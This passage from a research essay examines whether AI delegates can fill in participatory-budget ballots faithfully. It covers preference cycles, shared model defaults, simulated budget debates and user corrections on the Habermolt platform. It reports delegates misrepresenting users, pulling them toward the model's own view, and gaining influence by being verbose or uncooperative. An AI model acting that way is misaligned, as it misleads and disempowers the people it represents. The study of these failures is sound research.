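Averaging also assumes that a model has one underlying view and that its answers vary around it. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found evidence against this in seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people a runaway car might hit. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair repeatedly.

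Some of the models' choices were circular. When forced to choose, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Random errors can produce a few such cycles, so the researchers used a stricter criterion. If a model follows a single ranking with random noise, and it picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent, it should pick A over C at least 70 percent of the time. The models broke this rule more often than noise could explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

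Condorcet's three groups of residents also produced a cycle, although each resident had a consistent ranking. Chawla and colleagues propose that something similar happens inside an AI model, which may switch between several consistent rankings from one answer to the next. In most cases, a statistical model with up to five rankings predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as one with a single ranking. For the car dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

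If a delegate switches between rankings across runs, adding more runs only makes the average ranking more precise, so a developer should look at how the individual ballots are distributed before combining them.

Different rankings don't always reflect different values. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one, which looks like factual confusion. A delegate could be similarly confused about what a project involves. The extra rankings are also inferred statistically, and nobody has yet confirmed them by examining what happens inside the models.

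Other experiments found more consistent choices. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single set of values predicted 94.4 percent of the choices that seven models made in comparisons held back for testing. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they picked. Cycles were rarer in more capable models, partly because weaker models often picked whichever option was in a certain position.

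These findings are compatible with the audit's because both experiments used only one type of question. A model can answer consistently within each of two formats even if its answers differ between them.

### When an option gets better

If a city adds shade to a proposed playground at no extra cost, a delegate for someone who wants a playground should not give the playground fewer points. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this kind of consistency in *Incoherent Values?*. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement, ordered from worst to best. Models chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A consistent model would choose each version at least as often as the worse one before it.

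Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 percent of these sequences never went down, with a range from 10.1 to 80.1 percent. The models picked the better version 97.3 percent of the time when they compared two steps of the same ladder directly, but their choices were often inconsistent with that ranking when they compared the versions with something else.

The test is strict because a single choice in 20 going the wrong way can fail a sequence. Most sequences still rose overall, and some neighbouring steps may have been too similar to tell apart. The result is therefore better evidence of small reversals than of models having no values.

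Reasoning before answering made the three GPT-5.4 models more consistent. The smallest rose from 25.3 to 58.2 percent, above the 41.3 percent that the largest scored without reasoning. But GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5 to 70.7 percent when it reasoned first, so a developer can't assume that reasoning will make a delegate more consistent. Ajayi and colleagues also found that larger models were not reliably better, which seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' result. But the two tests differ, and a model can rank a fixed list without cycles yet answer inconsistently when one of the options changes.

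### From a model's values to a resident's

Mahajan, Chawla, Ajayi and their colleagues measured models' own preferences. None of them gave the model a person to represent, so a city can't use their figures to estimate how often a delegate would misstate a resident's preferences.

The form of the question matters most where the delegate knows least about its user. A resident may spend the whole interview talking about the ramps and never mention 27 of the 30 projects on the list. The delegate still has to decide whether to give those projects any points, and it may fall back on the model's default. If that default changes with the form of the question, the ballot will change too.

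The pricing audit is more directly relevant because its models represented someone, though they had only a sentence or two about that person. It shows that a short description is not enough to keep answers consistent. A long interview might be enough, because the model would have less to infer. Repeating the audit with increasingly long descriptions would test this.

### People are inconsistent too

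Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other, would probably have failed some of these tests too. Ford and colleagues had no human comparison group, and they acknowledge that what matters is whether models are less consistent than the people they stand in for. The simulations of the Aarau vote are closer to such a comparison for ballots because they cover both people and models.

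Evidence from other tasks does not yet show that AI delegates are generally less consistent than voters. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which ChatGPT made more coherent budget decisions than human subjects. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

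But even if AI models and people were equally inconsistent, they might be inconsistent in different ways. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), ten models rated how they would feel about winning or losing money, and also made choices involving wins and losses. When people choose, they usually weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains of the same size. The models weighed losses between 0.88 and 1.59 times as heavily. They treated gains and losses differently when they rated outcomes one at a time, but this difference largely disappeared when they chose.

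The same ballot form might lead a resident to shift points towards the playground and her delegate to shift points towards the road. Both would get the same consistency score, even though the delegate would get her ballot wrong.

### A consistent delegate can still be wrong

A delegate can be consistent across formats without being faithful to the person it represents. If it gave the road four points and the playground and the ramps three each for every resident, it would pass every consistency test described here but be useless to Ana, who needs the ramps. These tests only compare the delegate's answers with each other, so measuring fidelity requires comparing them with the person's own answers.

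Inconsistent answers are also hard to interpret. If a resident has one definite set of values and her delegate's answers contradict each other, at least one answer must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the contradiction alone. If her own preferences change with the form of the question, a faithful delegate's answers would have to change in the same way.

Measuring how faithfully a delegate represents someone requires that person's own answers. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants responded to three hypothetical energy scenarios and then read their agent's responses to them. Some felt badly misrepresented, while others thought the agent had expressed their views better than they could have themselves. Positive comments outnumbered negative ones. Some of the agents that performed poorly needed so much extra detail that they risked fitting only those three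 scenarios, so a fair test would use questions that weren't used to set up the delegate.

High agreement with human judges can also be misleading. For his study of when agents should check with users, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looked for certain words in each case. It agreed with the judges 69.1 percent of the time, more often than eight of the ten models did. But when he changed one important fact, such as whether the user could undo an action, the rule's decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of cases.

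A delegate that gave the ramps nine points whenever an interview mentioned a wheelchair could do well on average for the same reason. A city could catch this by changing one fact in the interview, such as whether the kerbs near the resident's home are already low, and checking whether the ramps still get nine points.

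## Whether errors in AI-written ballots cancel out in the count

A delegate can get its user's ballot wrong without changing the result if other delegates make the opposite mistake. If one gives the playground two points too many and another gives it two too few, the playground's total is still right. If this happened reliably, a city could accept quite low fidelity, and the case for AI-written points ballots would be much stronger.

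The best evidence that errors in AI-written ballots cancel out in the count comes from a study Majumdar and colleagues published in February 2026. They had AI models imitate more than 50,000 voters across 363 simulated elections, some based on the 2023 vote in Aarau. The AI-written ballots for Aarau often differed from the voters' own, but the winners under proportional rules were still fairly similar.

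### Who the simulated voters were

Most of the simulated voters were American. For the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, three models each imitated 17,010 survey respondents choosing between only two candidates. The smaller Aarau dataset covers two votes. The first was part of a survey before the real vote, in which 3,314 residents chose among five invented projects, such as bike lanes for CHF 40,000 and litter bins for CHF 5,000. The second was the real vote on 33 projects. The researchers could link 505 of its 1,703 voters to their survey answers, and six models imitated each of these 505 people.

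The models received a voter's survey answers, including their age, district and politics, the topics they cared about, and the groups they wanted projects to help. Without interviewing anyone, the models then filled in a ballot for someone with that profile. Leaving out the answers about topics and groups reduced agreement with the real ballots by 18.1 percent, while leaving out political interests reduced it by only 3.5 percent.

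The six language models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama3-8B, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. All are old by now, and newer models may write better ballots. A conventional neural network trained on part of the voting data did better than the language models by 1.7 percent on ballots and 2.9 percent on outcomes.

### Comparing ballots pair by pair

Majumdar and colleagues compare two ballots by checking which project each ballot puts higher in every pair. Suppose a resident gives the playground eight points, the ramps two and the road none. Her ballot puts the playground over the ramps, the playground over the road, and the ramps over the road. If her delegate gives the playground and the road five points each and the ramps none, it matches only the first of these orderings, because the measure ignores the tie between the playground and the road, and the delegate puts the road over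 the ramps. If it gives the playground six points, the ramps three and the road one, it matches all three. The measure therefore ignores strength of preference, which is the main thing a points ballot adds.

The researchers compare outcomes in the same way, with every winning project ranked above every losing one. Majumdar and colleagues had released a preprint in April 2025 that covered fewer models, and its figures are close to those in the journal:

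| Average agreement | Preprint, 2025 | Journal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and human ballots, actual Aarau vote | 5.2% | 5.68% |
| AI and human ballots, Aarau survey | 27.15% | 28.005% |
| AI and human ballots, US elections | 82.3% | 84.5% |
| AI and human outcomes, proportional rules | 68.8% | 69.9% |
| Same person in different ballot formats | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| GPT-3.5 in different ballot formats | 72.1% | 72.1% |
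| Llama3-8B in different ballot formats | 78.3% | 76.2% |

The first three rows are hard to compare because guessing works better when there are fewer options. A coin toss would match half of the votes in a two-candidate election. In the actual Aarau vote, the AI-written ballots supported about four of the 33 projects. A ballot with four random projects would match a given ordering of two projects if it included the higher one but not the lower one. The probability of that is 4/33 × 29/32, or about 11 percent.

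The rate expected by chance is higher than the models' 5.68 percent. It seems unlikely that models given the topics a voter cared about did worse than chance. The researchers may have divided the number of matches by something larger than the number of orderings in the person's ballot, but their description of the method doesn't settle this. The figure is therefore better for comparing models than for judging how often a delegate is right.

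### Whether people are more consistent than models

The gap between 97.1 and 72.1 percent suggests that people are much more consistent across formats than GPT-3.5. But the human figure is partly a result of how the researchers built the data. In the actual vote, people filled in only a points ballot. The researchers then derived an approval ballot by ticking every project with any points, and a single-choice ballot by taking the project with the most. The three ballots could therefore hardly contradict each other. The survey is a better test because residents answered in three formats, one after another.

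An older experiment, *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024), found a smaller gap. It had GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 vote on the same 24 projects as the Zurich students, in four formats. It then ranked the projects by total support in each format and measured how well the rankings agreed (1 means the same order). Agreement averaged 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. Because each ranking combines a whole group's votes, some individual inconsistency will have averaged out.

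Llama3-8B looks more consistent than GPT-3.5 in the table, but Majumdar and colleagues explain that it kept choosing from a limited set of projects, which partly accounts for the agreement among its ballots. That lack of variety is a bad sign in a delegate that has to represent different people.

### Why the winners match better than the ballots

A list of winners contains much less information than the ballots behind it. Aarau funded 17 of its 33 projects, and many different sets of ballots would have led to the same 17. A delegate can therefore misplace several points without changing which projects are funded.

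Agreement on outcomes also depended on the counting rule. It was 31.6 percent higher under the two proportional rules, equal shares and the related Phragmén's rule, than under a greedy rule. Majumdar and colleagues explain that under equal shares, low- and middle-cost projects need so little support that they tend to win regardless of who votes. Equal shares also funds more projects, which can raise the agreement score. When the researchers counted only as many equal-shares winners as the greedy rule had, equal shares' lead over the greedy rule shrank to 22.8 percent. This adjustment doesn't remove the advantage that cheaper projects have under equal shares.

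Aarau's project costs, which the preprint lists, show how large that advantage could be. If the city had ignored the ballots and funded the cheapest projects until the money ran out, it would have funded 19 projects for CHF 47,000. The 17 real winners cost CHF 49,400 in total and included the CHF 10,000 film nights, so at least 14 of them must have been among the cheapest 19. If the agreement score is the share of the real outcome's orderings that the other outcome matches, funding the cheapest 19 would score at least 57 percent. The models' average of 69.9 percent under proportional rules is higher, but much of it may have little to do with what the models knew about voters.

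High agreement on outcomes therefore doesn't show that the AI-written ballots represent anyone. Even a delegate that voted at random would do little harm if cheap projects won anyway. The study suggests that a city could roughly predict which projects will win.

### Voting for people who stay at home

Majumdar and colleagues see AI-written ballots mainly as a stopgap for people who want to take part but face barriers, such as poor digital skills. They don't advocate replacing voters who choose to abstain. To test the idea, they removed some voters from the Aarau data, added AI-written ballots in their place, and calculated how much of the lost agreement came back:

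recovery = (*C*<sub>AI</sub> − *C*<sub>low</sub>) / (1 − *C*<sub>low</sub>)

*C*<sub>low</sub> is the agreement with the full-turnout outcome when those voters are missing, and *C*<sub>AI</sub> is the agreement after AI delegates vote for them. If agreement falls to 80 percent without them and rises to 90 percent with the delegates, the recovery is 50 percent.

AI-written ballots recovered more when they replaced people who seemed likely to abstain than when they replaced random voters. Under equal shares, recovery was up to 50 percent higher for people with little political engagement than for random voters. Proportional rules recovered 7.53 percent more than the greedy rule on average. Recovery was not clearly higher for people with high engagement, trust and digital skills, whose choices were harder for the models to predict.

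These effects are small when counted in projects. The advantage over random voters averaged 0.71 additional projects under equal shares and 0.47 under the greedy rule. Equal shares also left little to recover, since it kept about 83 percent of its winners even when a random 80 percent of voters stayed away. If the outcome changes so little when most voters are absent, accurate AI-written ballots for them can't improve it much, and inaccurate ones may be hard to notice.

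The "abstainers" had all voted. The researchers used survey answers to pick them from 252 voters who had completed both surveys. They had to be voters because the test needs a real ballot for comparison, but people who really abstain may want different things from voters who resemble them.

### When errors cancel and when they don't

Suppose each delegate misjudges the points for a project by an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of *σ*, and the errors of any two delegates have a correlation of *ρ*. With *n* voters, the average error has a variance of

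*σ*² · (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

If the errors are independent, the correlation *ρ* is zero and the variance of the average shrinks towards zero as more people vote. With a typical error of two points per ballot, the average is off by about 0.2 points with 100 voters and 0.05 with 1,700. If the correlation is 0.25, the average is off by about one point with either number of voters. The formula resembles the one for averaging repeated runs of one delegate, with voters in place of runs. If the errors also lean in one direction, that bias adds to the error in the average and doesn't shrink as more people vote.

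Tests suggest that AI models do share errors. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) analysed 174,384 votes by 28 language models on questions with two possible answers. They predicted the quality of a committee's decisions much better when they allowed for errors that occur together than when they assumed errors were independent (an *R*² of 0.967 instead of 0.840). They also show mathematically that shared errors set a minimum error rate for majority voting, however large the committee.

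Running each delegate several times doesn't help either. In the experiments for *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for over 99 percent of voters, and Llama did so for 84 to 90 percent. Five runs were no better than one for the group of voters that the model represented worst.

### A model default that counts like twenty voters

An invented example shows how a shared default could affect a budget vote. One hundred residents have a budget of 10 units, so each resident's share is 0.1. They form ten groups of ten, and each group wants only its own project, which costs 1. If residents fill in their own ballots, each group's combined shares exactly cover its project, and the city funds all ten.

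Now suppose that AI delegates fill in the ballots, and that each ballot is a mixture:

AI-written ballot = (1 − *λ*) × the person's own ballot + *λ* × the model default

The default gives all its support to tree planting, which also costs 1 and was chosen by no resident. With *λ* = 0.2, each delegate moves a fifth of its user's support to tree planting. The 100 ballots then give tree planting 2 units of support, while support for each group's project falls from 1 to 0.8.

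| *λ* | Support for tree planting | Support for each group's project | People a group needs to fund a project of cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.8 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.7 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 20 |

Under the transfer rule, which funds a project once the money behind it covers its cost, tree planting is funded first. The surplus of 1 goes back to the voters, which raises the money behind each group's project to 0.9, still short of its cost. The city then spends its remaining 9 units on nine of the ten projects. Equal shares gives the same result if the city spends leftover money greedily, since everyone pays 0.01 for the trees and no group can then afford its own project.

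Ten residents get nothing they asked for, and a tie-break decides which ten. The outcome still looks nearly right because nine of the ten original winners still win.

Independent errors would do less damage than errors that all land on one affordable project, which the transfer rule funds. If each delegate put the same fifth of the ballot on a random one of 20 projects, each project would get about 0.1 units of stray support. The rule would eliminate projects with no other support and return that money to projects the voters wanted.

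### When a proportional rule mistakes a default for a group

Twenty residents who each put their whole ballot on tree planting would also give it 2 units of support, so the funding test can't distinguish them from 100 ballots that each have a fifth assigned to tree planting by default. A proportional rule, which is meant to protect minorities, therefore protects the default as well.

The size of this effect depends on how many people use the same model and how concentrated its default is. If a fraction *q* of voters use it, and the default puts a fraction *d* of its support on a project, the project gains support worth *qλd* times the budget. If that covers its cost, the project can win with no human supporters. In the example, tree planting costs a tenth of the budget, so with *λ* = 0.2 it would still win if only half the residents used the model. In Aarau, a default with the same *λ* on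 every ballot could have given one project CHF 10,000 in support, as much as the most expensive winner cost. If voters used several models with different defaults, or one model that spread its default over many projects, no project would gain as much.

The default also weakens the formal guarantees for minorities. If a delegate adds one point for tree planting to every ballot, its users lose the basic guarantee, which covers only voters who give no points to projects outside their group's list.

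A shared preference is not always the model's default. Perhaps everyone in the neighbourhood would like a few more trees, in which case a fifth of the support is the right share for them. The AI-written ballots alone can't show which is true, so a city would have to ask the model to vote without a resident's profile, and compare the AI-written ballots with some that residents filled in themselves.

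### Evidence that digital twins share a default

The largest comparison between individuals and their AI imitations covers consumer and social questions rather than budget votes. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of people who had each spent about two and a half hours answering over 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. The people and their twins then answered the same new questions in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes.

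If the twins' errors were independent, they would mostly cancel out in the averages. With about 700 participants per study and errors about as large as the differences between people, the average should be off by about 0.04 standard deviations. Instead, the averages were off by 0.35, which Peng and colleagues calculate is about as accurate as asking ten people.

The researchers also asked the model the same questions without information about a person to get its default answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.175 from the default and 0.252 from the answers of the people they imitated. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

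The twins' answers seem to combine a strong pull towards the default with a lot of individual error. If each answer were only a blend of the person's answer and the default, these distances would put *λ* at about 0.6, but the twins' answers would also correlate almost perfectly with the people's. The average correlation was only 0.2. The illustration with *λ* = 0.2 leaves out the individual error and may understate the pull towards the default.

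Some of the shared errors would matter in a public vote. Twins were more willing than their humans to pay taxes for better healthcare for everyone, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring. They were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. If delegates for a budget vote had similar biases, they might favour health projects more than residents do and represent poorer residents least accurately.

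Answers from twins based on the long questionnaire correlated better with people's answers than those from twins based only on demographics (0.197 compared with 0.145), so the questionnaire helped the model predict who would score higher than whom. It hardly improved accuracy, though, and the researchers got similar results with other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found similar problems, including with newer models such as DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Across 17 decision tasks, the models averaged between 67.8 and 72.0 percent accuracy, but the correlations between twins and people on single questions were mostly below 0.30. The twins' answers tended to be too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones.

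One of their tasks shows how such errors could change a vote. In a scenario about accepting a vaccine, about 45 percent of people typically refuse, but in five of the models only 0.2 to 9.4 percent of the twins did. If these twins voted on the question, few of them would vote the way nearly half the electorate would, and adding more twins wouldn't correct this.

Information that is more relevant may help, though. When Zhang and Ma had twins predict answers to a personality test, a selection of closely related facts about the person worked nearly as well as all the available information. Demographics worked much worse. This is consistent with the Aarau result, where answers about projects mattered most, and suggests that a delegate should first ask its user about the projects on the ballot.

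### Shared defaults in an earlier budget vote

Yang and colleagues had already seen defaults in their 2024 experiment with the Zurich projects. When the models were told only that the voter was a student in Zurich, GPT-4 strongly favoured bicycle projects and LLaMA-2 favoured projects for children. The students shared neither preference. When voters could approve any number of projects, the students approved between two and all 24, while GPT-4's ballots clustered around five.

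The researchers then gave the models each student's preferred topics, district and priorities. The average overlap between GPT-4's choices and the student's rose from 0.18 to 0.30, where 1 means the same five projects, and agreement between the overall rankings rose from 0.39 to 0.54. But GPT-4 relied too heavily on this information, and gave projects in the students' stated districts and favourite topics a larger share of its votes than the students did. This bias was also shared across ballots, and partly replaced the earlier one towards bicycles.

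Yang and colleagues also tried making the models' output more random. This made GPT-4's ballots differ much more from each other (from 0.44 to 0.67 on a scale where 1 means no overlap), but the overall ranking moved slightly further from the students'. So even if AI-written ballots vary, or opinions on a platform like Habermolt do, that isn't enough to show that delegates are drawing on what their users want.

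These models are long out of date, and newer ones may have different defaults. But the studies of digital twins suggest that the underlying problem has persisted. Delegates that share a model do not yet meet the independence condition in premise 4, so a city shouldn't assume that their errors will cancel.

### Correcting AI-written ballots with human ones

Real answers from some voters can reduce shared errors. In Gudiño-Rosero's work on policy proposals, AI predictions improved estimates of the group's preferences when fewer than 30 percent of people had been sampled, although the predictions were more accurate for some citizens than for others. Zhang and Ma used the real answers of a quarter or half of their participants to correct the twins' answers to each question. The correction nearly eliminated the differences between the average scores of humans and twins, but it had little effect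 on how well each twin's answers to single questions tracked those of the person it represented.

A city could do something similar by asking a random sample of residents to fill in their own ballots. If delegates gave tree planting an average of 1.5 points more than those residents did, the city could subtract the excess from the total. That would be enough for a greedy rule, which uses only totals. But proportional rules also depend on which voters support which projects, because they spend each voter's share separately. Subtracting 1.5 points from every AI-written ballot would correct the total, but it would also take points from the residents who really want the trees.

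## Who controls and corrects a delegate's vote

Residents could correct their own ballots more precisely than a city could by adjusting them all in bulk. A resident's authority over her ballot also depends partly on being able to correct it before the count. In several recent trials, AI systems have argued, voted or traded for real people, who rarely used the little control they had over the results.

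### A budget of 100 percent that nobody counts

In November 2026, Anthis and colleagues published the trial closest to a points ballot. Each person divided 100 percent of a budget among four priorities in AI policy, which is in effect a cumulative ballot with 100 points and four options. For AI in education, the priorities were giving all students AI tools (equity), restricting AI so that students learn on their own (independence), protecting students from harm (safety) and teaching how AI works (skills).

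To measure a person's influence, the researchers compared this budget with the one the group ended up with. They added up the differences, halved the sum and subtracted it from 100. With invented numbers:

| | Equity | Independence | Safety | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's budget | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Group's final budget | 25 | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Difference | 15 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The differences add up to 30, and half of that is 15, so the similarity is 85. The sum is halved because it counts every misplaced point twice, once where it is missing and once where it was added. Scores on this measure tend to be high. An even split of 25 percent each would score 80 against this person's budget, even if nobody had argued for it.

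In the simulations, five AI delegates discussed a topic in rounds, each speaking for one of 368 invented people. After every round, another AI system, the Policy Writer, drafted a budget, and its last draft became the final budget. The researchers started 6,000 discussions and dropped 53 because a model refused to discuss biological research. They randomly varied the instructions each delegate received, its place in the speaking order and the model it ran on.

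### What raised a person's influence

People had more influence if they told their delegate to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to argue for exact percentages. Delegates also had more influence if they spoke later in each round or ran on Claude Opus 5. Those that ran on Mistral Large had less influence than those on the other four models. Telling a delegate to argue more analytically made no difference.

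Anthis and colleagues repeated the experiment with 6,000 discussions in which every delegate ran on one of Google's Gemini models. The same factors mattered, and these were the sizes of the effects:

| Change | Effect on similarity, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | +0.36 |
| One step less cooperative on a ten-step scale | +0.34 |
| Arguing for the person's exact percentages | +2.45 |
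| Asking for more than the person wants | +2.12 |
| Speaking one place later | +0.44 |

The effect of having a delegate at all was also small. The final budget had an average similarity of 75.0 with the budget of a person in the group and 68.8 with the budget of someone who did not take part, a difference of 6.2 points. If the effect of length is steady, going from 5 to 100 words per message adds about 3.4 points, more than half of that difference. Going from the most to the least cooperative setting adds about 3.1 points.

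Everyone's budget added up to 100, but no counting rule used the budgets, so the equal totals didn't ensure equal influence. The Policy Writer read the discussion and chose the percentages itself. Its instructions were to move at least one priority by ten points or more in most revisions, unless the group clearly favoured the current draft. The delegates could not accept or reject a draft on anyone's behalf, and nobody asked the people they represented to do so. The same Gemini model was the Policy Writer throughout, and another model might respond differently to long or uncompromising messages.

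A simple average of the five budgets would have given each person a fifth of the influence, however much their delegate wrote. But people can gain by exaggerating under an average, much as voters can gain by concentrating their points under some counting rules. If four people want 20 percent for safety and the fifth wants 40, the average is 24. If the fifth person claims to want 100, it rises to 36. In the discussions, talkative delegates could influence the Policy Writer, but exaggerating worked no better than stating the real percentages, and in the first experiment it worked less well.

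Instructions mattered less when delegates traded goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed 69 of the company's employees and then bought and sold their belongings for them. The models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the items. Sellers who told their delegate to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from higher asking prices, and buyers who gave the same instruction didn't pay less. The choice of model made a clearer difference. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more as a seller than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.

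One likely reason for the contrast is that a buyer can refuse a bad offer and go elsewhere, while a member of a budget group has to accept whatever the writer decides. The market was also much smaller than the simulations, so a modest effect of instructions could have gone undetected. Like *Project Deal*, experiments by Imas and colleagues, cited in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), provide evidence that delegates can pass on differences between people. In those experiments, the results of delegated bargaining still varied substantially with the person behind the delegate.

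If a city let delegates argue over its budget, residents who knew how to instruct them, or could pay for a better model, would gain and their neighbours would lose. Under a counting rule, a better model could still help its user choose tactics, but arguing more wouldn't earn that user extra points.

### Taking part or having a delegate

Anthis and colleagues also ran a version with 746 American adults. Each of them went through three processes in random order, on a different topic each time, and then rated their satisfaction with all three:

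| Process | What the person does | Average rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debates with four AI agents that play other people | 7.6 |
| Delegate | Answers three questions, then a delegate debates for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Answers three questions, then one AI system writes the budget alone | 6.1 |

The researchers calculate that delegates closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches the questionnaires people filled in after each process, but in the side-by-side ratings above, delegates closed only a little over half of the gap. People rated the procedural fairness of delegates and direct discussion similarly, with no significant difference.

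Participants preferred to take part themselves, even though they generally thought that their delegate had represented them accurately. These judgments of accuracy explained almost none of the gap in preference. Users can apparently feel shut out even when their delegate says the right things. One participant wrote of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", and another felt that their agent "was steamrolled".

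Compared with the average participant, people who got a less cooperative delegate liked being represented more relative to taking part themselves. Such delegates also had more influence in the simulations, so users have two reasons to ask for one. If everyone does, no one gains an advantage and the discussion gets worse. Participants saw some of this danger, and 80 percent were at least moderately worried that people would manipulate the process.

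The discussions also changed what people wanted. Participants divided the budget again after each process, and their answers moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after a delegate spoke for them. By the end, many delegates were therefore defending a budget their users would no longer have chosen. A delegate could adapt its arguments when someone undermined its user's reasons, but it had to guess whether the user would also change their mind.

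Some of this movement may be noise. Everyone who filled in the budget twice went through one of the three processes in between, so the experiment can't separate persuasion from ordinary inconsistency. The 1.5-point difference between taking part and watching a delegate is better evidence, and it suggests that taking part changes people's minds slightly more.

People have been similarly reluctant to use other delegates. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which people programmed agents to play a game for them. The players had to reach a shared target or risk losing their money. Groups with delegates seemed to do better at this, but individual gains were very unequal, and most participants said they would rather play the game themselves.

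However, direct discussion in the American study meant chatting with four AI agents for a few minutes, and few public decisions would include such a chat for everyone. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to compare delegates with a discussion among humans, they were evenly split. Some participants also found it hard to keep up with the AI agents during the chat.

### Corrections that users rarely make

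The participants in that study could not intervene once their delegate had started. On Habermolt, the public platform that Low and colleagues described in May 2026, users can correct almost everything their delegate does. At the time of their report, the platform had hosted 140 discussions with 159 delegates and 2,404 opinions.

A delegate on the platform uses a written memory of its interviews with the user in every discussion. It writes an opinion, ranks the proposed statements, and may add a statement of its own for the whole group to adopt. The platform combines the rankings using the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time and resolves any cycles. A statement that a majority prefers to each of the others always wins.

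Because only one statement wins, a minority can't get a proportional share of the result as it can in a budget. Statements that many delegates can accept also tend to be vague. Low and colleagues had two AI judges compare winning statements with summaries written by a single AI system and decide which better represented each user's stored profile. One judge favored the winning statements in 62 percent of clear-cut cases, and the other in 93 percent. But the winning statements scored only 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale for how ready they were to put into practice. A budget ballot avoids much of this vagueness because its options are concrete projects with a price.

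The platform also fills in part of a delegate's vote. If someone proposes a statement after the delegate has finished its ranking, the platform inserts the new statement in the middle. With four statements already ranked, the new one comes third out of five. It stays there until the delegate next reviews the discussion, so the count can include a preference that neither the user nor the delegate has expressed.

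There are signs that delegates need correction. Opinions that delegates wrote from memory alone had an average similarity to each other of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. Delegates with more stored text about their user wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more similar to the others. For delegates that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, the average was 0.747. An interview about the topic may therefore be more useful than a long general profile.

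Users can edit, rewrite or withdraw an opinion at any time, and the platform then recalculates the winner. Of the 91 users whose delegates had submitted an opinion through the platform, only 8 had revised one. Each delegate had exactly one ranking per discussion, so the rankings, which decide the winner, show no sign of revision.

The other 83 users may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. The platform can't distinguish the two cases, which is a problem because silence then counts as approval. It sends a weekly email about one of the delegate's actions. A language model chooses the action by scoring each one for the risk of misrepresentation, but it compares actions with the stored memory, so it can't catch a mistake in the memory itself.

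A user's correction usually updates the delegate's memory, which affects future discussions but not what the delegate has already said about similar topics elsewhere. If a delegate has expressed the same wrong idea in 40 discussions, its user would have to find and fix each opinion by hand. Low and colleagues point out that this problem grows as the delegate becomes more active, which is also when it saves its user the most time. The platform also can't tell whether a user is correcting the delegate's mistake or has changed their mind, though only a mistake is evidence of a faulty delegate.

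### Why people may miss a delegate's mistakes

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (July 2026) gives a reason to doubt one possible remedy, which is to involve people more deeply from the start so that they know their delegate and notice its errors. For this paper, Michael Fell had 12 people in the UK help build delegates for decisions about household energy. They filled in a survey, corrected an AI system's description of them, and refined it further after seeing the delegate's answers in an interview.

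Afterwards, 10 of the 12 users strongly agreed that their delegate represented their preferences well. The users and their delegates then separately answered questions about five new scenarios, and the match was mixed. Some users took neutral positions, but the delegates never did, and the delegates were more likely to choose "strongly" than "somewhat". Whenever a delegate and its user took opposite sides on slowing electric car charging when renewable generation was low, the delegate was in favour and the user was against. The users worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the delegates mostly wrote about benefits to the grid.

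No participant could have seen this pattern, because each knew only their own delegate. They also rated it without having seen its answers to the new scenarios. During the interview, they had seen it improve after they corrected it. Fell suggests that people may also value something more because they helped make it, and may recognise themselves in general statements that would fit almost anyone.

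Participants sometimes came to agree with their delegate by changing their own position. One had supported a discount tariff tied to the time of day because it would discourage people from sitting in front of the television. The delegate instead stressed how hard some households would find it to shift their energy use. The participant came to agree and said that the delegate had cleverly captured everything they wanted. They may have changed their mind after careful thought, or the model's view may have replaced their own. A user who approves such an answer has formally authorised it, but the approval is weak evidence that the answer reflects what they wanted before.

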